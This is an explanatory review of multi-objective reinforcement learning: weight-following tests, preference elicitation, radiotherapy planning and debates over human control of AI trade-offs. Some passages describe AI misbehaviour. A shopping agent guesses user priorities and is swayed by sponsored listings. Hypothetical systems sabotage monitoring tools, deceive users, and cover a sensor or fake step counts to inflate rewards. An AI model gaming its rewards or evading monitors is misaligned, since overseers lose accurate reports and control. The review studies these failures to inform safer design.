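| Problem | Network | Hypervolume (millions) | Ordering score | Equivalent rank correlation |
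|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | Ordinary | 3.6 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 6a | Graph | 14.2 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 6b | Ordinary | 4.2 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 6b | Graph | 14.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 6c | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 6c | Graph | 33.7 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

The graph network has about four times the hypervolume of the other network, but on problem 6c its weights barely predict its results. A second graph network fell between these two on both measures in all three problems. A researcher who compared only hypervolume would choose the network that people can steer least by changing the weights.

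On these problems, at most a fifth of the weightings gave a result that no other weighting dominated. For most weightings, then, the person choosing could have got a better result by entering different weights.

The ordering score was still 0.89 with 20 simple objectives, each depending on its own product, so the number of objectives is not the main obstacle. However, the score is an average, so it can hide opposite results for different weights. In Snake, one weight worked almost perfectly and another had the opposite of its intended effect, but the three correlations average 0.05, as if none of the weights did much.

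### A training shortcut that narrows the range

Training choices that look harmless can weaken the response to the weights. Bonin and colleagues studied a shortcut that relabels past episodes by replacing the requested weights with the trade-off the agent achieved. Suppose a simulated hopping robot is told to balance speed against energy use, but falls over after a few steps. The algorithm then records its brief shuffle as the requested balance. After many such episodes, the network has been trained on only a narrow range of weights.

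Bonin and colleagues tested the shortcut with four algorithms on nine simulated tasks. It clearly harmed performance in 19 of the 36 combinations and improved it in one. In those 19, an average of 69% of weightings lost more than a tenth of the score that the algorithm reached without the shortcut. Blending the requested weights with the achieved trade-off in a 3 to 1 ratio cut that share to 6%. On one hopping task, relabelling half of the experience did no harm but relabelling all of it caused a collapse, which suggests that a network can learn from a minority of genuine requests.

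The standard version of the shortcut also had a simpler flaw, which Bonin and colleagues corrected before measuring the harm. It set negative results to zero before turning them into weights. Energy use always counts as a negative reward, so the relabelled weight on saving energy was always zero.

### Word order as a hidden weight

A request in words has no weights to compare with the behaviour, but a test can still change its wording. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested language models that shop for a user on simulated websites. In one experiment, the request named two preferences without ranking them, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life. The researchers then changed only the order of the two preferences.

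OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol completed 50 runs with each order of the two preferences, on tasks with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. One product was best on both preferences, but the agent never found it because it never looked past the third page. It therefore had to choose between products that were better on one preference or the other. Among the products it inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the preference named first in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the reverse order. In its explanations, the agent said that the user wanted to prioritise whichever preference came first.

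The users in these tasks had not expressed a priority, and the agent didn't ask for one. It guessed that whatever they mentioned first mattered most. The guess has some basis, since people often do mention the most important thing first, but a user who happened to mention battery life first would get a different laptop without knowing why.

Websites can also shift the choice. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of runs on neutral websites, but in only 17.3% when the sites used common sales techniques such as sponsored listings and late fees. In another test, agents visited one inferior product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the researchers moved it into a sponsored slot, agents bought it in 48 of 60 runs.

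Li and colleagues then added a procedure that made the agent write down the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying. On the large tasks with the sales techniques switched on, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 0% to 80%. A smaller open model using the same procedure had a success rate of only 4.2% on an easier set of tasks.

### New situations and changes midway

A convincing test would vary one weight at a time, keep the others in the same proportion to each other, and report each objective separately in units that matter to the person choosing the trade-off. It would cover several training runs and include a comparison with an agent that ignores the weights. For systems that take instructions in words, it would also change details that shouldn't matter, such as word order.

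The test should also cover situations that were not in the training, because people who learn what a weight does in one situation will use it in others. In *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) trained eight methods on tasks whose conditions, such as floor friction, changed after every episode. They compared each method's hypervolume with the best known for each condition. The best method reached 66% in a lunar landing task, 56% with a hopping robot and 7% in Super Mario Bros. On a Mario stage left out of training, the results were close to zero.

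Hypervolume doesn't measure whether the agents followed the weights, but their routes through a maze with lava give some evidence. Under three weightings of lava damage against time, an agent trained only on that maze took the best routes, while an agent trained on many mazes wandered at random.

For the hopping robot, the weights were chosen to give the highest score on one fixed goal, which mostly rewards moving forward without falling. On a normal floor, the best weights favoured forward speed. On a slippery floor, they balanced speed against keeping the body upright. When the robot also had an unbalanced body and loose joints, they favoured staying upright and using little effort. Even with one unchanging goal, a selector would therefore have to change the weights as conditions changed, and would need some way to find the right ones.

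Selectors may also change the weights while a system is running. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this in a one-minute game of Tetris. The weights favoured quick drops and clearing several lines at once for the first half, then shifted entirely to rotating pieces for the second. The agent began to rotate pieces much more often after a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps. A single game can illustrate this effect but not measure it. A full test would repeat the switch between many pairs of weightings, record how long the old behaviour lasts, and check whether the system can recover if the old behaviour has left it in a bad position, for example if a truck is already too close to the car ahead when the weight on safety goes up.

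## Can people tell which trade-off they want?

A network that follows its trade-off weights perfectly is useful only if the person choosing can supply the right ones. A stored set of policies has the same problem, because someone has to recognise the best policy. Researchers have tried several ways to help people choose.

### Ways to choose

The most direct way for people to choose a trade-off is to state a weight for each objective. To do that, they have to know how much of one objective they would give up for another, in whatever units the engineer picked. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue that numbers are an unnatural way to express preferences, and that the scores people give can change with their mood or the weather.

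People can choose from a chart of the available results instead of setting numerical weights. The front is a curve for two objectives and a surface for three, but no single chart can show it for eleven. Software can give each objective its own slider, but the person then has to watch how moving one slider shifts the others.

Comparing two outcomes takes people less effort per answer than ranking several, but it may need many rounds. Ranking gives more information per answer but requires people to keep more in mind. Describing the trade-off they want in words takes the least effort, but someone or something else then has to turn the description into weights.

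### Estimating a person's preferences step by step

Zintgraf and colleagues built a tool that uses a person's comparisons and rankings to work out what they want. It assumes that the person has a utility function u, which gives every value vector a score, and that doing better on an objective never lowers the score. The function doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so the tool could lead the town with the delivery robot to policy C if C is in the set.

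The person can't write u down, so the tool estimates it with a Gaussian process. For every possible value vector, the model gives an estimated utility and a standard deviation that measures its uncertainty. It assumes that similar value vectors have similar utilities, so an answer about one policy also changes the estimates for policies with similar value vectors.

The tool starts by assuming that all objectives matter equally, which steers the first questions towards promising policies. In simulated tests, this assumption helped early on but later limited how much the estimates improved, so Zintgraf and colleagues recommend dropping it after the first few questions.

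The person then compares two policies. The tool allows for mistakes by adding a random error, with standard deviation σ, to each utility. The chance that the person prefers v₁ to v₂ is therefore

P = Φ((u(v₁) − u(v₂)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If σ is 0.1 and the utilities differ by 0.1, the person picks the better policy about 76% of the time.

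After each answer, the tool updates its estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives more probability to the utility functions under which that answer was likely. The exact result has no simple formula, so the tool approximates it with a normal distribution. It also adds comparisons without asking the person, treating every policy shown as better than an imaginary policy with the worst score on each objective and worse than one with the best score on each.

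To choose the next policy to ask about, the tool calculates the expected improvement of each candidate:

EI = (μ − u\*) Φ(z) + s φ(z), where z = (μ − u\*)/s

Here μ is the candidate's estimated utility, s is its standard deviation, u\* is the estimate for the best policy so far, and φ is the normal density. Suppose B is the best policy so far, with an estimated utility of 0.7. C has an estimate of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and E has an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected improvement is 0.0004 for C and 0.045 for E, so the tool's next question is about E. Although C has the higher estimate, E's estimate is so much less certain that E has a better chance of beating B.

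The system can carry out every candidate policy. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that showing impossible options could bias people and give them unrealistic expectations.

With paired comparisons, the person compares each new policy only with the previous winner. With ranking, the person places it in an ordered list of all the policies seen so far and can rearrange the list. If a new answer contradicts an old one, the tool keeps both.

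There is no formal stopping rule. One could stop when the largest expected improvement becomes very small, but in Zintgraf and colleagues' studies, sessions ended when time ran out or the person said they were satisfied.

### Job offers and Amsterdam traffic

In simulations with five objectives, ranking led to better policies than paired comparisons, especially when the simulated person often made mistakes. Zintgraf and colleagues then recruited 50 online workers to choose among job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Each worker had one minute per method.

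The workers answered about 15 paired questions per minute, but only 8 to 10 ranking questions. The jobs they got were about equally good under both methods. More of them felt that the tool understood them when it used pairs, yet ranking was the most popular method. Sorting jobs into groups was the least popular, which surprised the researchers.

Each worker read a description of an imaginary person's preferences and tried to answer as that person would, which gave the researchers a correct answer to score against. The study therefore shows that people can apply a preference they have just read, but not whether they know their own preferences.

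A second test addressed that question more directly. Engineers simulated rush hour in one of Amsterdam's busiest traffic areas under 256 settings of the traffic controls. The 11 objectives included delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. After the researchers removed the dominated settings, 75 remained. Two experts from the city then used the tool to find the setting they liked best.

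Both experts preferred ranking. They were satisfied after 8 and 12 ranking questions, compared with 22 and 20 paired questions. Each session took between two and six minutes, and each expert spent longer on the method they used first. The two experts chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairs.

So at least one expert must have ended up with a different setting depending on how the tool asked its questions. With only two experts and no way to measure how much they really liked a setting, we can't say which setting was better. But the result suggests that someone can be satisfied with a choice even when different questions would have led them to another.

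### Demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

Later work has tried to infer the weights for a preference-conditioned policy. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated household robot to find objects while balancing five objectives, such as speed, exploration and safety. Someone using the robot at midnight while a child sleeps would want a high weight on safety, because collisions make noise, while someone in a hurry would want a high weight on speed.

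The system can infer the weights in three ways. A person can steer the robot through the task once, and the system then searches for the weights that make its network most likely to take the same actions. The person can also compare recorded runs, or write an instruction that ChatGPT turns into weights.

Hwang and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the inferred weights with weights chosen by experts. They also showed people two runs, one produced for a given scenario and one for a different scenario, and asked which run better suited the given scenario. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

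| What the person supplied | Similarity to experts' weights | Matched to the right scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.36 | 55% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two runs | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five runs | 0.86 | 59% |
| One written instruction | 0.61 | 60% |

Equal weights on all five objectives would have a similarity of at least 0.45 to the experts' weights, whatever the experts had chosen. On this measure, 50 comparisons of single runs did worse than using equal weights without asking the experts, and it took 500 comparisons to reach 0.90. Comparing groups works better because all the runs in a group share the same weights, so their common tendency is easier to see than in a single run.

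The preference weights ChatGPT produced from written instructions were further from the experts' weights than those from a demonstration, but people matched the resulting runs to the scenario slightly more often. Even the best method was only 15 points above guessing, so people often could not recognise the preference in the robot's behaviour. This may be partly because the network doesn't always change the robot's behaviour clearly when the weights change.

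The system in *MORAL* uses demonstrations to learn the rewards themselves, then learns the weights from comparisons while the policy is still training. It treats the weights as uncertain and revises their probabilities after each answer. Suppose that it begins with every weight on the delivery robot's task equally likely, and that the person prefers B to A. MORAL's formula gives the probability of that answer at weight w as

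P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(7w − 5))

The probability of this answer is 82% at a weight of 0.5 and 21% at 0.9, so the answer makes high weights less likely. The average weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, where B is the best policy.

MORAL asks about the pair of runs whose winner it is least able to predict, because either answer rules out a large share of the possible weights. With the robot, it could begin with A and E, which are equally likely to win before the person has answered any questions. However, the formula also gives two identical runs a 50% chance each, and asking about those would seem pointless to a person and reveal nothing.

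In a simulated fire, where the system had to rescue six people and operate an extinguisher, MORAL reached the intended balance with 25 answers. A standard method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons rescued about as many people but spent less than a third as long fighting the fire. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it also had demonstrations and a ready-made reward for using the extinguisher.

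A computer program with fixed preferences gave all of these answers. When one answer in ten was random, the learned balance moved sharply away from the intended one. Even with three random answers in ten, the questions MORAL chose did slightly better than randomly chosen questions answered without errors, so choosing questions well can make up for some inconsistency.

MORAL also limits what a selector can get. In one test, the program choosing between runs always preferred the one that broke more vases, but the system learned to break fewer. Both sets of demonstrations had avoided vases, so no weighting of the two learned rewards could favour breaking them. This protects against a malicious selector if the demonstrators agreed on the right behaviour, but it would also block a selector with a good reason to disagree with them.

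### Learning the objectives from comparisons

A system can also learn the objectives from comparisons when nobody can write down a reward for each one. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show a teacher two short clips of behaviour and a weight vector, and ask which clip is better under those weights. They train a reward model, which has a separate output for each objective, to predict the answers, and then use envelope Q-learning to train a policy on the learned rewards.

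Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher's answers are enough to recover the whole Pareto front. The teacher can judge one objective at a time, which reveals whether one policy dominates another. These judgments would keep policy C in the robot's set, although no weighted sum selects it. The proof assumes a teacher who can compare any two clips under any weights, never changes their mind, and always prefers X to Z if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z.

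In the tests, a program that knew the true rewards gave the feedback. In some tasks, the method matched a system trained directly on those rewards, and in simulated energy storage and motorway driving it did better. But each round of feedback required judging 300 pairs of clips under 10 weightings, or 3,000 answers. A person working at the pace of the workers who compared job offers would need more than three hours per round.

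The questions are also harder than they look, because to answer "Which drive is better if speed counts 0.7 and safety 0.3?" people have to apply numerical weights, which comparisons were supposed to let them avoid.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward model for each teacher. In a factory, for example, ordinary operators can judge whether a robot put an object in the right place, while specialists can judge whether its grip was stable. The standard version asks each teacher to judge under slightly varied weights, but Adikari and colleagues report that a simpler version without this step also learns good compromises. In simulated robot tasks, their method came closer than the alternatives to a system that knew the true rewards.

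The system then trains a set of policies that weight the teachers' judgements differently, and each stakeholder picks one. This suits cases where each teacher is an expert on one objective. If the teachers simply want different things, the stakeholder is deciding whose wishes matter more, and may not know how a given weighting affects speed or safety.

Sometimes a person can't choose between two outcomes because each is better in a way that matters. Most methods force a choice or discard the question. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equal, or that the two are incomparable. Let δ list how much better the first outcome is on each objective. The model gives the four answers these scores:

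- first is better: half the sum of δ
- second is better: minus half the sum of δ
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × spread(δ) + β

The spread is large when each outcome is strong where the other is weak. The constants α, β and γ describe the person. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. For the robot's policies B and E, δ is (7, −4). With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the person says "incomparable" 87% of the time and prefers B 8% of the time.

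Drago and colleagues prove that less can be learned from these answers as the number of objectives grows. With two objectives, the answers determine the underlying rewards except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. Policies that are best for some weighting of the learned rewards are then Pareto-optimal for the true rewards, though they may not cover the whole Pareto front. With three objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same answers, and some of the resulting policies are only approximately Pareto-optimal. Beyond three, Drago and colleagues describe the guarantees as vacuous, although the best policy for equal weights can still be recovered.

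This limit concerns what an algorithm can learn from a person's answers. It doesn't show that people can't think about more than three objectives. The Amsterdam experts were satisfied with their choices among settings with eleven objectives. But a system could predict every answer a person gives and still be wrong about what they value.

### Doctors choosing radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy provides evidence from experts. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the organs around it, and *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* (2026) links badly resolved trade-offs to side effects and a lower quality of life. Usually, a specialist called a dosimetrist designs the plan, and the doctor sees it only when it needs approval.

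Some planning software instead computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans in advance and gives the doctor a slider for each objective. Moving a slider blends the stored plans and immediately updates the picture of the dose. The blend is itself a treatment, so no random choice is needed, unlike when mixing the robot's policies.

Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, asked doctors to plan treatment again for 22 patients they had already treated, without seeing the original plans. The doctors used about 9 sliders for prostate cases and 15 for brain tumours.

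| | Prostate | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's usual time (estimate) | 7 minutes | 20–25 minutes |
| Doctor's average time with sliders | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Average over the later cases | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |

The estimates came from interviews and published figures. Müller and colleagues also estimate that dosimetrists would save about 20 minutes on a prostate case and up to 55 on a brain case.

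The doctors' plans were about as good as the originals but made different trade-offs. For prostate patients, they spared more of the rectum and bladder from high doses but covered less of the safety margin around the target. For brain tumours, they gave a higher maximum dose to the brainstem.

Two weeks later, the doctors compared their own plans with the dosimetrists' without knowing which was which. They preferred their own plan in 5 of the 22 cases and the dosimetrist's in 12, and had no preference in the other 5. The difference was not statistically significant, and the doctors considered every plan acceptable. Still, if they could reliably find the trade-off they wanted with the sliders, we would expect them to choose their own plans more often.

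A second doctor, who had done none of the planning, judged the ten prostate cases and preferred the first doctor's plans 5 to 3. The first doctor had preferred the dosimetrists' plans 6 to 2. So the disagreement may reflect differences between doctors as much as a failure of the sliders. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* (2018) reports that the chosen plan varies appreciably with the doctor's experience, and that doctors with little experience find the choice demanding.

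Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, used similar software to protect the swallowing muscles of ten throat cancer patients. Choosing a plan took 27 minutes on average, or 40 including computing the set of plans. They consider this too long to offer the method to every patient. The planner selected 15 objectives but used only nine of the sliders. The average dose to the muscles fell by 2.0 to 3.4 gray, the unit of radiation dose, but the dose became less even within the target and fitted its shape less closely.

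Howard and colleagues also cite a study in which cancer doctors scored the same kind of plan differently from one another, and a doctor's own scores varied when they scored plans again. Doctors agreed with each other no more than they agreed with medical physicists.

The choice also depended on which plans the software happened to find. For one patient, Howard and colleagues computed the set of plans ten times with identical settings. Seven of the ten sets included plans that met the dose limit for the upper swallowing muscles without breaking the stricter limits. The difference probably came from randomness in the software's search. A doctor who saw one of the other three sets would have concluded that the limit could not be met for this patient.

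## How much control does the choice give people?

A doctor with a slider for each organ can reject one trade-off and pick another before treatment starts. Some researchers want people to have the same control over any AI system whose decisions involve conflicting values. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for this. It responds to *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward could account for every ability that makes up intelligence.

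Silver and his co-authors gave the example of an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help and set up a company. Vamplew and colleagues think this example should worry us because it resembles a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up all resources. They argue first that a single reward is not enough for intelligence, and second that even if it were, a system built on one would be too dangerous. The claim about human control is part of the second argument, so it can be right even if the first is wrong.

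### The case for leaving the choice open

Philosophers disagree about what makes an action right, and basic values vary between people and cultures. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that we can't expect anyone to specify the right rewards on the first try. They also think engineers shouldn't decide alone. A self-driving car has to balance travel time and energy use against harm to its passengers, other people, animals and property. Its engineers are probably not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car once it's on the road.

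Priorities also change. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), a post on an online forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley mention that opinions on climate change, animal rights and public health have shifted quickly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) If the owners of a single-reward agent change its reward, the agent can still use what it knows about the effects of its actions, but it needs new experience to learn what the new reward favours and performs badly in the meantime. An agent that learns a separate value for each objective can learn about other trade-offs while it follows the current one, and switch as soon as the weights change.

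The size of this advantage depends on how the agent learns. An agent that plans with a model of the world can adapt to a new reward immediately if someone gives it the reward as a formula. A commenter on *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), a post by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, made a similar point and added that psychologists use this difference between planning and habit to study mice. When the reward at the end of a maze changes, a mouse that plans can change its route quickly, but a mouse that relies on habit must first reach the end several times. So separate values help habit-driven agents a lot and planning agents less.

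Vamplew and colleagues also value the explanations an agent can give when its objectives are kept separate, like the one from the household robot that broke a vase. But the accuracy of an explanation depends on the agent's estimates. If the robot had underestimated the chance of hitting the dog, it would have given a clear but false reason.

### Reviewing and adjusting

Vamplew and colleagues add a review to the phases of learning, selection and execution. After an incident, or at a regular inspection, an overseer looks at what the system did and decides what to change. The remedy depends on the fault:

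| Fault | Example with the delivery robot | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People dislike the trade-off | The robot runs A, and residents object to its safety score of 1 | Select another policy, such as B |
| The predicted values are wrong or very uncertain | The robot runs B, but on icy pavements its safety score is 3 instead of 6 | Train further on the same objectives |
| Nobody gave the system a reward for something that matters | Residents complain about noise at night | Add an objective and train again |

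New circumstances can also call for a new selection when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a school might open on the robot's route.

An overseer can often identify the fault by comparing the predicted value vector with the measured results. If they match and people are still unhappy, the selection is wrong or an objective is missing. The comparison is harder when events are rare. Suppose the robot's designers predicted one collision per 1,000 runs. Even if they were right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more collisions in the first 1,000 runs, so three collisions would suggest an error but not prove one.

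Only a new selection takes effect immediately, so people have immediate control only over trade-offs that the engineers anticipated.

Vamplew and colleagues want the system to recognise some unfamiliar trade-offs itself. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose controller has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The controller could detect that it is uncertain and ask a person, or shut down if nobody is available. If the parrot flies into the production line, there may be no time for either, so the controller has to act and report its decision for later review.

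The overseer can be a person, the system itself or another AI system, though a system that reviews itself raises its own problems. In a 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that already does some of this overseeing itself. It learns a set of policies and watches how its user reacts. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of what the user wants and selects another policy. The user doesn't have to set any weights, but has to rely on the agent to interpret their reactions correctly.

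### Is this just a more complicated objective?

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (2021), made a related case on the same forum and invited criticism. Byrnes asked whether their approach really differed from ordinary reinforcement learning, since the agent seemed to be just maximising a single objective S(V), where V is the vector of values and S is the function that turns it into one number.

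A weighted sum with fixed weights is a single objective. Smith said that in their work the agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines the values only when it chooses an action. He wouldn't call that a single objective, though he thought the question was partly about wording. Another participant pointed out that it matters whether the agent transforms the rewards or the learned values.

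Smith and colleagues favour functions that magnify losses and shrink gains, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) has that shape. Suppose an objective receives −2 at one step and +2 at the next. Applying f to the total gives f(0) = 0, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the temporary loss. Applying f to each reward and then adding gives about −6.4 + 0.9 = −5.5, so the agent has a strong incentive to avoid it.

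In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues explain that expressing a threshold as a single reward means withholding the reward until the end of a run. The town, for example, wants a safety score of at least 7 and then as many deliveries as possible. The robot's safety score might reach 7 and then fall after an accident, so the robot can't be rewarded until the run ends. This delay makes learning slow, and the robot has to keep track of both scores during the run to make good decisions.

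Giving a reward after each run also commits the town to judging runs one at a time, so the robot would learn C even if the town cared about averages and preferred a mixture of B and E.

Byrnes noted that a person can inspect V and can change S while the system is running, and that no single objective, however complicated, can provide either ability. He thinks brains do something like changing S, since a plan that involves eating becomes more attractive when someone is hungry and less attractive when they feel sick.

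In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes gives the example of a system that is considering a change to its own thinking. Its programmers can't tell from a single high value whether the change is part of a plan to sabotage their monitoring tools or an improvement they would welcome. Separate values would at least show which rewards the system expects to gain, but not how it expects to gain them. A plan to help the user and a plan to deceive the user could both have a high value for user approval.

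Byrnes estimates that predicting 20 values instead of one would add only a few percent to the computation. But the system still needs a single number to compare plans, and the part that suggests actions still learns from a single total. After the weights change, that part would keep suggesting the old actions for a while. Byrnes expects the system to reject most of them once it evaluates them with the new weights, though it might carry out some from habit. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this delay because it is trained on many weightings in advance, but its response to the weights can be weak or even reversed, as in Snake.

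*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) accepts part of the criticism of *Reward is Enough*, which Silver and Sutton also co-wrote. It says that pursuing a single reward signal does not, on the surface, seem to meet the needs of an AI that users can steer towards any goal. It suggests a neural network that creates a suitable reward for each user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination in response to the user's feedback. Both sides now want a reward that users can change, but they disagree about whether users should see and set the combination directly or a network should learn it for them.

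### What nobody measured

The selector can only weigh objectives that someone decided to measure, as the city with the polluted school found. The learning algorithm may even discard the policy people would want. If two of the delivery robot's policies both score (8, 6), but one drives under bedroom windows at night, the algorithm may keep only the noisier one because the scores don't measure noise.

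A system may also worsen outcomes that its objectives leave out. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising some variables will often push the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of this for a system with limited resources. As the system shifts resources towards the attributes in its objective, each further gain is worth less. If the losses elsewhere don't shrink in the same way, the total benefit to people can fall without limit.

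Suppose that x is the robot's effort on deliveries, y is the quietness of the streets, and x + y = 10. If the true benefit to the town is 2√x + y, the best choice is x = 1, with a benefit of 11. A robot that optimizes only for deliveries keeps raising x. At x = 4 the benefit is 10, the same as with no deliveries, and at x = 100 it is −70. Adding a weight for safety wouldn't solve this, because the robot's objective still wouldn't include quiet streets.

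One remedy is to add objectives. Smith and colleagues argue that each objective guards against pursuing the others too far. For instance, a system that optimized only for human happiness might keep people in comfortable captivity, but an objective for autonomy would penalize that. Byrnes suggested, half-jokingly, a vector with thousands or millions of entries. *Law Informs Code* holds that any set of rewards will still leave out something relevant.

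Adding objectives also causes problems besides extra computation. Smith and colleagues admit that a longer list may not make a system easier to predict, because the objectives can combine in exponentially more ways. A very cautious system with many objectives might also never act, though they think its hesitation could be a good time to ask a person.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* considers a robot that can keep every attribute, including the unlisted ones, at its current level. This would stop the streets from getting noisier, but the robot would have to detect changes in things that nobody had told it to measure. Keeping them fixed would also block useful changes. The review cycle can also add a missing objective, but only after someone notices the harm and correctly identifies its cause.

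### When the measurement is wrong

An objective on the list may still be badly measured. Suppose the delivery robot's safety reward depends on collisions detected by a bumper sensor, and training produces policy F, which drives with the sensor covered and is as fast as A. F's recorded score is (10, 10), although its true safety score is 1. On the recorded scores, F dominates every other policy, so a method that keeps only the Pareto front would discard the rest. The selector would then get F with any weights.

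In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes points out that a fitness assistant rewarded for steps could do well by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. He also imagines a network that chooses among reward functions by adjusting 100 coefficients, and argues more generally that this choice doesn't help if every available function leads a powerful system to behave dangerously.

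The argument applies equally to a person choosing weights. It depends on the claim that every option is bad, which is much stronger than the claim that some rewards are flawed. Byrnes bases this stronger claim on what very capable agents would do, and he agrees that developers can find and fix such faults in today's systems.

In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues suggest using several independently specified rewards for the same thing. For example, the designers might add a second safety signal based on reports from pedestrians. F would then score 10 on task, 10 on the sensor and 1 on the reports, so it would no longer dominate the other policies.

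A weighted sum could still pick F. With a weight of 0.5 on task and 0.25 on each safety signal, F scores 7.75 and B scores 7. Using the lower of the two safety signals solves this, because F's safety score becomes 1 and its total drops to 5.5. Byrnes's 2021 post mentions taking a minimum as a way to act only when every component of the reward is favorable. The minimum works as long as the signals don't fail together, as they might if the robot also learned to avoid streets where people report accidents.

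Another option is to let people's judgements define what an objective means. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a list of named values and represents each as a ranking of behaviours by how well they fit it. The engineer who installed the sensor then no longer defines safety. However, someone still has to choose the values, and the people ranking behaviours can be misled if they don't see everything that happened.

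### Limits on the weights

Even with good objectives, a user may choose weights that harm other people. A shopkeeper who sets the robot's safety weight to zero gets policy A, and pedestrians bear the risk. Someone therefore has to limit the selector's options.

The simplest limit is a minimum weight. If the safety weight must be at least 0.3, the robot runs B or E and never A. But that result depends on which policies exist. If further training found a policy scoring (14, 1), it would beat B at any task weight above 0.45, so a selector could choose it without breaking the rule. A minimum safety score of 6 is more reliable, because it excludes A and the new policy whatever the weights.

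*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) reports that a method for language models uses Chebyshev (also spelled Tchebycheff) scalarisation to keep critical objectives such as safety above a mandatory threshold. The scoring rule can't guarantee this by itself, because when the safety weight is zero, the weighted shortfall on safety is always zero. The threshold has to be a separate rule that the selector can't change.

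Thresholds also have drawbacks. In a toy problem with breakable bottles, Smith and colleagues found that an agent learned faster with a flexible but cautious trade-off than with a rule that put safety first up to a threshold. A participant in the forum discussion suggested combining the two by giving safety objectives as a group priority over performance objectives and letting the agent make cautious trade-offs within each group.

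Whoever sets the threshold has a kind of control that the selector lacks. If the developer sets it, engineers regain some of the decisions that Vamplew and colleagues wanted to take away from them. That may be reasonable for a limit that nearly everyone accepts, such as not running people over, but it is harder to justify when the limit settles a question people disagree about.

### Who selects

People with a stake in the same system may want different things. Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 overview defines stakeholders as everyone who uses a system or feels its effects, and sets two conditions for serving all of them. The objectives must cover everything that any stakeholder considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect all their interests.

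The stakeholders could vote on a set of policies, although this takes time and voting systems have well-known flaws. Alternatively, a formula could combine their preferences. Vamplew and colleagues describe two that favour fairness. The generalised Gini function sorts people by how well they do and gives the largest weight to whoever does worst. The Nash function multiplies the scores of n people and takes the nth root, so one very low score greatly lowers the result.

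Suppose the delivery robot serves a parent, who puts a weight of 0.2 on deliveries and 0.8 on safety, and two shopkeepers, who care only about deliveries. Under A, the parent scores 2.8 and the shopkeepers score 10 each. Under B, the parent scores 6.4 and the shopkeepers score 8 each. The Gini function below gives a weight of 1/2 to the lowest score, 1/3 to the middle score and 1/6 to the highest.

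| Method | A | B | C | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.60 | 7.47 | 4.80 | 3.40 | A |
| Gini | 6.40 | 7.20 | 4.40 | 2.20 | B |
| Nash | 6.54 | 7.43 | 4.68 | 2.02 | B |

A majority vote would also choose A, since it is both shopkeepers' first choice. The same people with the same policies get a safety score of 1 or 6 depending on how they combine their preferences. Learning a set of policies doesn't determine how to combine them, so somebody has to decide that separately.

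Some methods also let people gain by exaggerating their scores. If the parent multiplied all their scores by ten, averaging would select E, the parent's favourite. The Nash function would still select B, because multiplying one person's scores by a constant doesn't change its ranking of the policies.

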